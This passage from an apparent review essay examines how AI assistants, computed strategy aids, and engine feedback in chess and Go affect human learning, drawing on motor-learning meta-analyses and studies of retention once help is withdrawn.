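A learner with an AI assistant also has to decide how much of the work to do herself. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave people feedback on that decision. Their 704 participants practised fractions and then took a test without an assistant. During practice, most had an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between exercises, some saw a message about how much help they had asked for so far and what this meant for their learning.

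The message roughly halved the odds that people asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised their odds of success on the test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Someone who would otherwise get 60% of the answers right would get about 69% right.

Maier and colleagues also tried changing the incentives. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole solution. They found no evidence that this changed either outcome. By contrast, the penalty in the planning tutor seemed to matter more than the explanation. But that penalty was a delay after a bad click, which is immediate and unpleasant, while missing out on a few points is easy to ignore. Fraction exercises are also not a sequential task.

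### Giving people the strategy

A computer that can work out the best strategy could simply show it to people. Skirzynski and colleagues developed a program that turns a computed strategy into a short flowchart of yes-or-no questions. In the original game, people following the flowchart click on corners until they find a +48 and then stop.

They tested it in three versions of the game, with 119 to 157 people in each analysis. The table shows the median score as a percentage of the best strategy's average score.

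| Where rewards vary most | No flowchart | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 83 | 92 |
| First step | 76 | 81 (not significant) |
| Same at every step | 43 | 67 |

The flowchart helped least when rewards varied most at the first step, where people's natural habit of looking at the nearest rewards already works well. It helped most in the version with no obvious place to start.

A fourth experiment, with 440 people after exclusions, compared flowcharts with the kind of feedback on moves that Callaway and colleagues used. Across the three versions, the median score was 20.1 points with the flowchart and 14.3 with feedback. Skirzynski and colleagues conclude that flowcharts convey good strategies better than performance feedback does.

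That comparison favours the flowchart, because people could see it during every test trial. The feedback group had to work out a strategy from comments on earlier moves, and those comments were a poor guide for the reasons given above. The experimenters also told the flowchart group to follow the chart and paid them for doing so, but paid the feedback group for their scores. The experiment shows that people can follow a flowchart, but not what they would remember without it.

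Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, replaced the flowcharts with step-by-step instructions, which 42 people found easier to follow. In a second experiment, they gave people two sentences of optional advice on choosing a mortgage and planning a road trip. The mortgage advice was to look at the longest-term interest rates first. People with the advice picked the cheapest mortgage 81% of the time, compared with 47% for people without it. On the road trip, people with the advice scored 276 points, compared with 237 for those without it.

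These are large gains for two sentences of advice, but again the advice stayed on the screen. Becker and colleagues say their experiments can't show whether people understood the strategy or only did as they were told. A test without the advice would be easy to add, and it matters because help can leave people worse off when it ends. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people in which those who lost access to an AI assistant after only 10 to 15 minutes did worse, and gave up more often, than those who had never had one. Written rules might do less harm than an assistant, since people still have to carry out the steps themselves, but nobody in the flowchart or mortgage experiments was tested after the rules were taken away.

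### One tip for a busy kitchen

A flowchart covers the whole strategy, which may be too much to remember in a complicated job. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri looked for the single most useful tip instead. (The journal version appeared in 2026 as *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.) Players managed a virtual kitchen, assigning chopping, cooking and plating to workers with different skills, and tried to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible.

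The program took records of earlier players' decisions and a computed estimate of each action's value. For every possible tip, it asked how much would change if those players had followed it:

gain = average of Q(s, action with the tip) − Q(s, action the player took)

It chose the tip with the largest gain. This favours advice about decisions that matter, and ignores places where people differ from the best strategy without losing much. The calculation assumes that following a tip would not greatly change the situations players face.

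In the harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and then four rounds without the chef. The best possible time without the chef was 34 steps. These are the results for the last round:

| Tip | Source | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.8 |
| "Server should cook once" | Earlier players' favourite | 37.6 |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | Most common action in the best strategy | 38.4 |
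| "Server should cook twice" | The program | 37.1 |

The program's tip saved players 0.7 steps on average, about a fifth of the gap between unaided players and the best possible time. The effect was larger for some people. In the last round, 19% of players who received the program's tip found a perfect solution, compared with under 1% in every other group.

In the easier version, where the chef stayed for all three rounds, 35% of players with the program's tip finished in the best possible time, compared with 24% of those without a tip. Players without a tip averaged about 23.9 steps. Bastani and colleagues give the tip group's average as 22.5 steps in one place and 22.99 in another.

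The tip about plating was correct, since the best strategy has the sous-chef plate twice, but players who saw it did worse than players who saw no tip. Plating comes late in the process and cooking was the bottleneck, so the tip may have drawn attention to the wrong problem. A grader that marks every departure from the best strategy as equally bad could do the same.

People also needed time to accept good advice. The server is slow at cooking, so the tip to have her cook twice seemed wrong to many players. Some ignored it until their own approach had failed. The proportion who followed it more than doubled over four rounds.

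Bastani and colleagues compared the groups only on rounds in which players saw their tip, so they did not test how players did without it. The best sign of learning is that people given the program's tip also adopted other parts of the best strategy that nobody had told them about, such as having the server chop only once. They may have worked these out themselves, but some of the changes could follow from obeying the tip, since a server who is busy cooking two burgers has less time to chop.

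### Using a good strategy in the wrong place

Clear strategies are easy to misapply. In a further experiment, Callaway and colleagues found that people kept using the strategy the tutor had taught them in a new environment where it had no particular advantage. The researchers take this as evidence that people learned a specific strategy and gained little insight into why it worked.

Bastani and colleagues found something similar when they asked players who had finished three rounds of the kitchen game with a full staff what advice they would give if the chef left. The most popular answer was that the server shouldn't cook, which is right only when the chef is there.

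Callaway and colleagues think this problem needs solving before anyone uses their tutors in the real world. All their training trials rewarded the same strategy, so people never had to decide whether it applied. Mixing in trials that call for a different strategy would show whether process feedback can teach that decision too.

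## Do the gains last when the feedback stops?

People who trained with the planning tutor still did better 24 hours later, but most of the other experiments described so far ended on the day they began. Researchers who study movement have used delayed tests for decades, and their textbooks teach that feedback after every attempt helps people during practice but makes them retain less. The evidence for that rule is weak, but there is also little evidence that constant feedback builds lasting skill.

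### The guidance hypothesis

Suppose someone is learning to pour 200 millilitres of water into a glass by eye. If a scale shows her the amount after every pour, she can use each reading to correct the next pour, and she will soon be accurate. But she has little reason to notice what 200 millilitres looks like in the glass, which she will need to know when the scale is gone.

This worry is the basis of the guidance hypothesis, which Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed in 1984. According to the hypothesis, feedback after every attempt steers people towards the right action during practice, but they come to rely on it and do worse once it stops. People who get less feedback should therefore do worse during practice but better later, a pattern researchers call a reversal effect.

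Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, suggest several ways this could happen. The feedback may become part of the task, so that removing it disrupts performance. It may distract people from their own sensations, so they never learn to notice their own errors. It may make them change something after every attempt. If a person's pours naturally vary by 10 millilitres, correcting an error of 5 only adds to the variation.

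Many of these experiments gave people a measured result, such as a movement time in milliseconds. That is more helpful than a grade because it also shows which way to correct, so the findings may not carry over to feedback that is only "good" or "bad".

### Waiting for the graph

*Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) reports research for the US Army in which 72 students tried to move a slide along a track in exactly one second, reversing direction twice on the way. Each student made 140 attempts, which the experimenter plotted on a graph. One group saw the graph after every attempt. The other three groups saw it after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts, so they got much the same information, but later.

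The main measure was the gap between a person's average time and the one-second goal. During practice, it averaged 22.3 milliseconds for people who saw the graph after every attempt and 52.1 for those who saw it after every 15. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did not differ significantly. Two days later the order had reversed, with gaps of 50.6 milliseconds for the first group and 25.6 for the second. (One sentence in the Army report attaches these last two figures to the wrong groups. The report's discussion makes the direction clear, and so does the abstract that Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989) published.)

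The statistical evidence for this reversal is fragile. The test for a difference between the four groups after two days gave F = 2.8, just above the significance threshold of about 2.75. The groups were about equally consistent from one attempt to the next but differed in how far people's average drifted from the goal. This fits the idea that those with constant feedback had not learned to notice their own errors.

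In a companion experiment, Schmidt and Shapiro gave students feedback on either every attempt or every third attempt, with 102 attempts in both groups. Two days later, the groups did not differ significantly. The report's summary nevertheless presents better retention from less frequent feedback as a finding.

Schmidt and Bjork describe a 1990 study by Carolee Winstein and Schmidt that got clearer results. One group received feedback on every attempt. The other received it on every attempt at first and then less and less often, for half the attempts overall. The groups did about equally well in practice, but the group with fading feedback did better afterwards, and its lead was larger after two days than after ten minutes.

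A simpler explanation for results like these is that people who practise some attempts without feedback have rehearsed the conditions of the test, while people who always had feedback meet them for the first time. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007), in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, think this may account for much of the evidence. If it fully explained the results, people trained with constant feedback should do best on a test that also has constant feedback. But when Winstein and Schmidt ran that test in one of their experiments, the group with fading feedback still did better.

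### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments by putting them on one scale. Researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. The result, written g or d, is by convention called small at 0.2 and large at 0.8.

*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* is preregistered, meaning its authors recorded their plan in advance. They found 74 eligible articles, but most lacked data they needed. After writing to the original researchers and measuring published graphs, they could use 37 studies with 1,145 people. Less frequent feedback had a benefit of 0.06 on tests straight after practice and 0.21 on tests about a day later, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

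This result removes much of the support for the claim that the effect of feedback frequency depends on when people take the test, but it doesn't refute the claim. A difference of 0.15 with a p-value of 0.47 implies a standard error of about 0.21, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.26 to +0.56. That range includes both no change and a fairly large reversal. The analysis also compared only the two kinds of test and left out practice, where constant feedback is supposed to help.

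McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) included practice in a larger analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, which combined 61 papers with 2,228 people. They found no significant effect of reduced feedback at any point, and the effect did not change significantly between practice and the delayed test. Results varied widely between studies, and none of the study characteristics they examined explained why.

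McKay and colleagues also concluded that the studies were severely underpowered, meaning they had too few people to detect a realistic effect. The 37 studies in the preregistered analysis averaged about 31 people each, or 15 per group. If the true benefit is 0.21, a study of that size has roughly a 9% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would take about 360 people per group. A small study reaches significance only if it observes a difference of at least about 0.75, more than three times the estimated effect, so a reader who sees mainly the significant results will greatly overestimate the effect.

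Marschall and colleagues found evidence of that kind of selection. They could calculate effects for 40 studies, while another 44 had not reported enough statistics. They then counted how many studies in each set supported the reversal effect:

| Stage | Supported it, full statistics | Supported it, missing statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 14 of 25 | 4 of 43 |
| Test after a few minutes | 11 of 22 | 2 of 28 |
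| Test after a day or more | 15 of 25 | 4 of 23 |

Researchers evidently reported results more fully when those results fitted the hypothesis, so a meta-analysis that leaves out incompletely reported studies will tend to overestimate the effect. From the fully reported studies, Marschall and colleagues estimated that less feedback lowered practice performance by 0.21 and raised performance on the later tests by 0.22. The second estimate is almost the same as the 0.21 in the preregistered analysis, but both analyses probably include many of the same experiments and share their bias.

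Less feedback may have a small long-term benefit or none. Nobody has shown that grading every attempt does lasting damage to a movement skill, but trainers also have no reason from these analyses to think that people need feedback every time. Marschall and colleagues draw that practical conclusion, which matters when a human instructor has to provide the feedback.

### Does it depend on the task?

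The averages may hide differences between tasks. Marschall and colleagues found a later benefit of less feedback in laboratory tasks (0.38) and in studies with more than 90 practice attempts (0.55), but no consistent pattern in sports, possibly because an athlete such as a golfer can see where the ball went and so never depends entirely on the instructor. These subgroups contain few studies, though, and the reversal effect was clearer in the weaker studies than in the better ones.

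Some researchers think the effect of frequent feedback depends on how complex the task is. They argue that on a simple task, learners soon know what to do and extra feedback only makes them dependent, whereas on a complex task they need as much feedback as possible. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised a complicated movement for two days and took a test without feedback on the third. Those who had received feedback on every attempt did better than those who had received none, and those who had received it on half their attempts fell in between. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* reports a similar advantage for constant feedback in learning an unfamiliar arm movement.

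Other results don't fit this explanation. In *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill*, gymnasts who received less frequent feedback retained more, although the skill was hard. This may be partly due to the use of bandwidth feedback, in which the coach comments only when an error exceeds a set limit. The learner can take silence to mean "good enough" and so loses little information. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* tested a balance task with feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of attempts. It reports improvement only in the 67% group, and no group did better than the others on a related task. These studies tend to be small, so some of the disagreement is probably due to chance.

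It is also unclear which side of such a divide the Tower of Hanoi would fall on. The player can see the disks, as the golfer can see the ball, but a beginner can't tell without the grade whether a move has brought her closer to the target.

Letting learners decide when they want feedback is an obvious compromise that appears to bring little benefit. Early experiments on movement suggested that it helps, but McKay et al. (2022), in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, put the benefit of letting people control parts of their practice close to zero. St. Germain et al. (2023), in *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, reached a similar conclusion about feedback in particular. People in the puzzle experiment who could buy grades rarely did so, which is consistent with these findings.

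### Managers who see too little go wrong

A movement such as pouring water takes a feel for the right amount, while someone making decisions, as in solving a puzzle or running a business, needs a rule for what to do in each situation. Far fewer experiments have tested whether frequent feedback interferes with learning such rules. Schmidt and Bjork cite one by Lael Schooler and John Anderson, in which people learning the programming language LISP did worse during practice but retained more when they got less feedback.

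Jodi Goodman and Robert Wood examined how specific feedback is, rather than how often it comes. A trainee running a simulated business might learn only that output fell below target, or she might learn which of her decisions caused the shortfall. The more specific the feedback, the closer it is to corrective feedback.

Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx (2004), in *Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning*, found that more specific feedback improved performance in practice, but that the advantage disappeared after a delay or a change in the task. People who received more specific feedback also explored less. The guidance hypothesis predicts that the early advantage will become a disadvantage, but no clear disadvantage appeared. Goodman and colleagues suggest that people given more and less specific feedback may have learned in different but equally useful ways.

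A second experiment shows what those differences might be. Goodman and Wood (2004), in *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning*, tested separately how well people had learned to respond when things were going well and when they were going badly. More specific feedback helped people learn to respond when things were going well, partly because it changed which situations they met in practice, but it harmed their learning of how to respond when things were going badly.

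Two trainees might each manage 20 simulated weeks, one with precise advice and the other with vague reports. Suppose output collapses in 2 of the first trainee's weeks and 8 of the second's. The first has the better practice record, but the second has had four times as many chances to learn how to recover from a collapse. The first may do better if the final test is an ordinary week, while the second may do better if it is a crisis.

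In *Feedback specificity, information processing, and transfer of training*, Goodman, Wood and Chen asked 48 trainees to talk aloud while running a simulated furniture factory, to see how they were thinking. Those who got less specific feedback did more deliberate reasoning and saw more of the difficult parts of the task. The researchers report that these two factors together affected how well people coped with a new version of the task, so neither alone guarantees better learning. With only 48 people, chance could easily distort an analysis that traces effects through two factors at once.

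The same thing could happen in the Tower of Hanoi. Someone who takes back every move the program marks as bad never gets far off course, so she gets no practice at recovering. The people who saw grades still did better on the five-disk puzzles, at least immediately, so any harm from this was probably smaller than the benefit. A test that started them from an awkward arrangement might have produced a different result.

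### How many grades does a learner need?

Researchers can reduce feedback by lowering the proportion of attempts that receive it, the total number that do, or both. Schmidt and Shapiro recount an old finding by Edward and Ina Bilodeau that, for simple movements, progress in practice depended on the number of attempts with feedback, not the proportion. On that view, attempts without feedback neither help nor harm.

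Vandist and colleagues found the same in a 2009 experiment on sorting patterns into categories. People who were told whether they were right on half their attempts eventually did as well as people who were told every time. People who got feedback on a quarter of their attempts failed to learn the categories, but they succeeded in a second experiment with twice as many attempts. The experiments measured learning during practice, so they don't show what people would have remembered a week later.

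Too much feedback may also slow people down. Nakkyeong Choi and Rohae Myung varied the frequency of feedback in a simulated task where the situation kept changing. People took longer at low and high frequencies than at moderate ones, and Choi and Myung attribute the slowness at high frequencies to overload. Speed doesn't show whether people retain a skill, but an operator who has to read a grade every few seconds has less time to watch the system.

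Adding rewards or punishments does not seem to make learning last longer either. In 2016, Adam Steel and colleagues trained people on either a sequence of key presses or a task that required precise control of force, and tested them up to 30 days later. Punishment improved performance on the sequence and worsened it on the force task. Neither reward nor punishment improved retention on either task.

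### Why feedback sometimes makes people worse

The best-known general meta-analysis of feedback, published by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi in 1996, combined 607 effects from many kinds of task, based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but it made performance worse in more than a third of cases.

Even if feedback always helped, chance would produce some negative results, but far fewer than the studies found. Each effect is based on an average of 39 observations. If the true benefit were 0.41 in every study of that size, about one result in ten would be negative. Kluger and DeNisi also concluded that neither sampling error nor the difference between praise and criticism could explain the harm.

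They explain this by where feedback directs a person's attention. It can direct her to the details of the task, to her effort, or to herself, and it becomes less effective as her attention moves towards herself. A chess student who reads "this move leaves your rook undefended" thinks about the rook, but one who reads "you played worse than 80% of your club" is likely to think about her standing in the club, which won't help her find a better move.

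Kluger and DeNisi based this explanation on comparisons between studies that differed in many ways, and noted that the effects also depended on poorly understood features of the task. Their average includes performance while feedback was available, so it can't show how much people retained. Still, the explanation gives designers a reason to grade the move, as the puzzle's "bad move" does, rather than publish a ranking of players, even one calculated from the same grades.

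### A test that could show lasting skill

An experiment on lasting skill needn't be complicated. For the Tower of Hanoi, it could use these four groups:

| Group | Training on four-disk puzzles | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | Shows how well people do with no practice |
| Ungraded | Practice without grades | Separates the effect of grades from that of practice |
| Graded | A grade after every move | Tests the feedback itself |
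| Faded | Grades on every move at first and on none by the end | Tests whether people do better if they gradually lose the grades |

Testing whether training had a lasting effect requires an untrained comparison group, which is easy to forget. Suppose the graded and ungraded groups both solve half the puzzles a week later. Both kinds of training worked if untrained people solve only a quarter, but neither worked if untrained people also solve half.

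The researchers also have to decide whether to give everyone the same training time or train everyone to the same level. People who see grades solve more puzzles in the same number of attempts. *Optimizing Long-Term Retention and Transfer*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), reports that the level people reach in training is the best single predictor of how much they retain. Giving everyone the same training time shows which method achieves more per hour. Training everyone until they solve, say, eight puzzles shows whether grades add anything beyond helping people reach that level, but the ungraded group will then practise for longer. Schmidt and Bjork point out that experiments on word pairs in the 1960s mixed up these two questions, because people with less feedback needed more practice to reach the same standard.

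Everyone should then take the same test, without grades, after a delay that suits the purpose of the training. If the training prepares people for something that happens once a year, a test after two days reveals little about whether they will be ready.

Taking an early test can change the result of a later one. In an experiment by Thomas Landauer and Robert Bjork that Schmidt and Bjork describe, people saw photographs of faces with names. They later recalled 66% of the names they had seen once and then tried to recall four times, compared with 58% of the names they had seen five times. Different people should therefore take the immediate and delayed tests, as in the planning experiments.

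The delayed test should include familiar puzzles and new ones, such as five-disk puzzles and puzzles that start deep in the wrong part of the graph. Half of each group, chosen at random, could take the test with grades and the other half without. If the graded group does better than the others only when grades are present, its members have learned how to use grades rather than how to solve the puzzle.

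The test should also reward every group in the same way, so that everyone has the same reason to try hard. Soderstrom and Bjork recount a 1930 experiment in which rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food and seemed to learn little. When food appeared on the eleventh day, they quickly did about as well as rats that had received food all along. They had been learning the maze but had no reason to show it. People who practise without points could also seem to have learned less than they have.

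Finding out which method taught trainees most requires testing them, not just asking them. When Alan Baddeley and D. J. A. Longman compared practice schedules for learning to type, people learned least from the schedules they liked best.

Finally, the analysis should treat each person as one observation, however many puzzles she attempts. If each person attempts five puzzles and the correlation between her results is 0.3, the experiment needs about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 13-point gain from the original experiment. About one in six people failed to return for the second day of the planning experiment. With similar losses, the researchers would need to recruit nearly 110 people per group, compared with 20 in the original. Even that would be far too few if the true effect is as small as the one the meta-analyses estimate for feedback frequency.

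## What do years of computer feedback in chess and Go show?

An experiment on lasting skill could take months or years, but chess and Go players have already trained with computers for that long. A strong program can score every move they make, including moves from games played before the program existed. Tournament rules ban the use of these programs during play, so tournament games show what players can do unaided. Professional Go players improved soon after programs stronger than they were became available. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from feedback on their moves, because players could also practise against the programs and memorise the programs' recommended moves.

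### How an engine scores a move

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions by searching through possible continuations and estimating how far ahead one side will be if both play well. The usual unit is the centipawn, one hundredth of the value of a pawn.

Take the player who lost her rook after moving her knight on move twelve. Suppose the engine's evaluation is +30 if she castles, which is her best move, and −470 if she moves the knight. The centipawn loss of the knight move is the difference:

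30 − (−470) = 500

The best move has a loss of zero. A player's average loss over many games measures how well she plays without relying on who won.

The same loss matters more in some positions than in others. Losing a rook usually decides an even chess game, but a player who is already a queen and a rook ahead will probably still win. Go programs therefore score a move by the estimated probability of winning. If the best move gives a player a 55% chance and the move she plays gives her 52%, she has lost 3 percentage points.

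These scores are evaluative feedback. Most programs also show the best move, which is corrective feedback. A player who only plays against the program gets neither, though its replies may exploit her mistakes. A player who memorises the program's recommended moves may do well in familiar positions without knowing why the moves are good.

### Playing against a computer

Home chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were almost impossible to get in the Soviet Union until 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this difference to study how access to one affected more than 20,000 players in over 500,000 tournament games.

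Access raised players' Elo ratings by about 11 points on average. The Elo system converts a rating lead of D points into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

*When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 study of AI in elite training, puts the gain at roughly 11 rating points a year, but the original model estimates an average difference in rating, not a gain that builds up each year. An 11-point lead raises the expected score only slightly, from 50% to 51.6%.

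The timing suggests that the computers contributed to Western players' advantage, which appeared after 1977 and disappeared after 1989. The benefit was also limited to players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time, and it was larger in countries with fewer chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. But Gaessler and Piezunka knew only where players lived, not whether they owned a computer.

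Players with access to computers were worse at taking advantage of an opponent's blunder. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest this is because computers rarely blunder, so people who practise against them don't learn to exploit blunders. As in Goodman and Wood's business simulation, what people learned seems to have depended on the situations they met in practice.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In February 2017, the public gained access to Leela, another program stronger than any human. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared the moves of 1,241 professionals before and after Leela's release. The study used a later version, Leela Zero, to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019.

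Before the release, the average move left a player's winning probability 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards, this gap was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of roughly 30%. The number of serious errors, which cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 points, fell by about a third.

Several findings suggest that the programs caused the improvement, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in the programs was lower. Younger professionals, who probably used the programs more, improved more than older ones, and their win rate against older players rose from 53.1% before the release to 58.5% after it.

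Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program weaker than the professionals. They conclude that players learned from the newer programs' superior moves, not just from extra practice. But Crazy Stone both played worse and evaluated moves less accurately than the newer programs, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of playing against a strong program from that of reading its evaluations.

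Early chess computers gave players only a single move, whereas the Go programs showed several good moves, the probability of winning after each, and the likely replies. One professional, who ranked first in the world in 2020, described studying the suggested moves, learning from the probabilities, and using the program to predict opponents' moves. Choi and colleagues had no data on how individual players used the programs, so their results combine the effects of all these uses.

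*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) found that the best chess players also improved markedly in the late 1990s and again in the late 2010s. The first improvement coincided with the spread of personal computers and the internet, which also made it easier to find opponents and study other people's games. The second followed the arrival of engines based on neural networks.

### Memorised moves or better judgement?

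After Leela's release, younger players became 3.1 percentage points more likely than older ones to choose the program's top-ranked move. This is good evidence that they learned from programs, but players who had only memorised moves would show the same pattern.

The improvement was also concentrated in the opening, the part of the game easiest to memorise. Younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. If both figures describe the same games, the average for moves 31 to 180 was about 0.02 points, a tenth of the gain in the opening. Choi and colleagues suggest that programs help most early in the game because players face more uncertainty there, but memorising would produce the same decline. The figures also leave out any improvement in later moves that younger and older players shared.

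Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tested the memorisation explanation directly. They scored 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, looking at the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. They scored the moves with KataGo rather than Leela Zero, so the improvement isn't just a result of Leela Zero giving higher scores to moves in its own style.

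Their tests looked at moves that players were unlikely to have memorised:

| Moves examined | Result | How memorising might still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differed from KataGo's best choice, about 60% of the total | Quality still rose | Players may have memorised another program's choice, or a second-best move |
| Moves 21 to 50, when almost every game has left all earlier recorded sequences | Quality still rose | Familiar patterns can recur in one corner of a new position |
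| Replies made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's best moves | Quality still rose | Players can also study replies to common departures |

No single test rules out memorising, but together the tests make it unlikely that players just repeated long sequences. These results are the best evidence here that training with programs improved people's judgement in new positions. Even a player who recognises a corner pattern has to decide whether the usual move suits the rest of the board. The tests don't show whether the improvement came from reading evaluations or from playing against the programs.

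### Who asks for feedback?

Lichess, a free chess website, lets players ask an engine to analyse a finished game. The analysis shows how much each move gained or lost and what the best move would have been. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) used the site's records to study who requests this feedback and whether they improve. The records show whether a game was analysed but not who requested the analysis, so they used only games against programs, where they could be reasonably sure it was the player being studied. This gave them 403,010 games by 52,251 people.

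Players requested an analysis for 15% of games. The estimated probability of a request was 21% after a win but only 11% after a loss, even though losses probably contained more mistakes to learn from. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to analyse their losses.

Riedl and Bogert suggest that people avoid reviewing defeats to protect their self-image. Some players may also skip the review because they already know what went wrong, as when they lost a queen to an obvious oversight. The analysis on Lichess is free, unlike the grades that people could buy in the puzzle experiment, so cost is not the reason.

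### Did the analysis help?

The effect of feedback seems at first to depend on whether players analyse their wins or their losses. Players' moves in later games were about 0.05 points more accurate on a 100-point scale for each earlier loss they had analysed, and about 0.05 points less accurate for each win. In an earlier version of the study, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert concluded that feedback on failures helps and feedback on successes harms.

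Players who choose to analyse their games may differ from those who don't, so analysis can seem to help even if it has no effect. Suppose half of all players are keen and will improve by 3 points whether or not they analyse their games, while the other half are casual and will improve by 1. If 60% of the keen players and 20% of the casual ones analyse their games, those who do will improve by 2.5 points on average and those who don't by about 1.7.

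Selection can also make help look worse than it is. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who requested help did worse after it was removed. This could be partly because people who were already struggling asked for more help.

Gaessler and Piezunka, Choi and colleagues, and Shin and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole groups of players, whether or not each person used a program. Their results could still reflect other changes at the same time, such as better teaching or more international competition.

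In the newer version of their study, Riedl and Bogert tried to remove the effect of motivation statistically. They first predicted whether a player would request an analysis, based on whether she had used the feature before and how many games other people analysed that day, a number that partly reflects whether the service was working properly. They then treated the difference between this prediction and what the player did as a sign of her motivation, and included it in their model of performance. After this adjustment, the estimated benefit of analysing losses and the estimated harm of analysing wins both fell to about zero.

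This is weak evidence that analysis doesn't help. Keen players probably discover the feature sooner, so having used it before may be a sign of motivation. The published table also probably contains a mistake, because it marks the adjusted effects as highly significant although both round to 0.00 with standard errors of 0.01.

Players also received little feedback. Although the data cover more than five years, the average player analysed only 1.2 games. The study followed each person for at most 50 games against programs, which took an average of 53 days. Riedl and Bogert also couldn't tell whether players studied an analysis carefully or just glanced at it. Their results show that making analysis available may do little for most people, but they don't show what regular, careful study would achieve.

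Random assignment would deal with only part of the selection problem. In the chess-club experiment, for example, students who could request help still chose how often to do so. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the general point that randomising access still leaves people to decide how they use AI.

### Does the gap between strong and weak players grow?

The studies disagree about whether weaker players catch up:

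| Study | Comparison | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaessler and Piezunka | From 1980 to 1988, the spread of ratings grew less in Western Europe than in the Soviet Union | Smaller |
| Choi and colleagues | The weakest professionals reduced their average loss per move by up to 49%, and the top tenth by up to 45% | Slightly smaller |
| Riedl and Bogert | Each analysis went with an accuracy gain of 0.037 points for the stronger half and 0.021 for the weaker half | Larger |

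Riedl and Bogert conclude that access to analysis widens the gap between stronger and weaker players, because stronger players use it more and seem to gain more each time. But they did not adjust these gains for motivation. If analysis has no effect of its own, as their adjusted results suggest, it can't be what widens the gap. Riedl and Bogert leave open the possibility that stronger players pull ahead because they work harder, and might do so with books or puzzles instead.

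Differences between the players could also explain the disagreement. Professional Go players have strong reasons to study, so the weaker ones may use a program as seriously as the best, but many people on a free website play for fun. Feedback may therefore narrow the skill gap when everyone uses it seriously and widen it when only the most motivated do, though none of these studies tested that.

Experience may matter even when researchers control who gets access to AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which AI improved patent lawyers' drafting. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than the control group. The AI helped with the work itself, so the result may not apply to feedback given afterwards.

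### New moves and fewer openings

Programs also changed which positions players practised. After the programs appeared, professional Go players began to leave previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues found that, allowing for the player and the stage of the game, the first new move in a game was about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves before the programs appeared and about 0.09 points worse afterwards. They suggest that the programs encouraged people to explore, though they could not show that the exploration caused the better play.

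On Lichess, the variety of openings fell by 0.14 standard deviations after updates to the analysis feature, but rose by 0.19 after unrelated updates. The fall was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Players who had requested more analyses were also more likely to repeat an opening they had used recently.

These findings can both be true, because players may abandon old sequences and then settle on the same new ones. Repeating a few good openings should improve a player's results in the positions that follow, but it gives her less practice at finding moves in unfamiliar positions.

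## Can feedback build and keep operators' skills?

Chess and Go players who train with programs still choose every move themselves in tournaments. Many operators get less practice because automation does the work and they step in only when it fails. Their skills fade between these interventions, and thinking skills often seem to fade faster than manual skills, though practice quickly restores lost skill. Feedback also helps, at least in the short run, but few studies separate its effect from that of the accompanying practice, and fewer test people months later.

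### How much skill people lose

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 articles in which people learned something, stopped using it and took a later test. On average, people scored 0.95 standard deviations lower than at the end of training. The loss was larger for cognitive tasks such as problem solving (1.15) than for physical ones (0.75), but these figures come from different experiments, so the type of task may not be the only reason for the gap. Most of the results (88%) came from laboratories.

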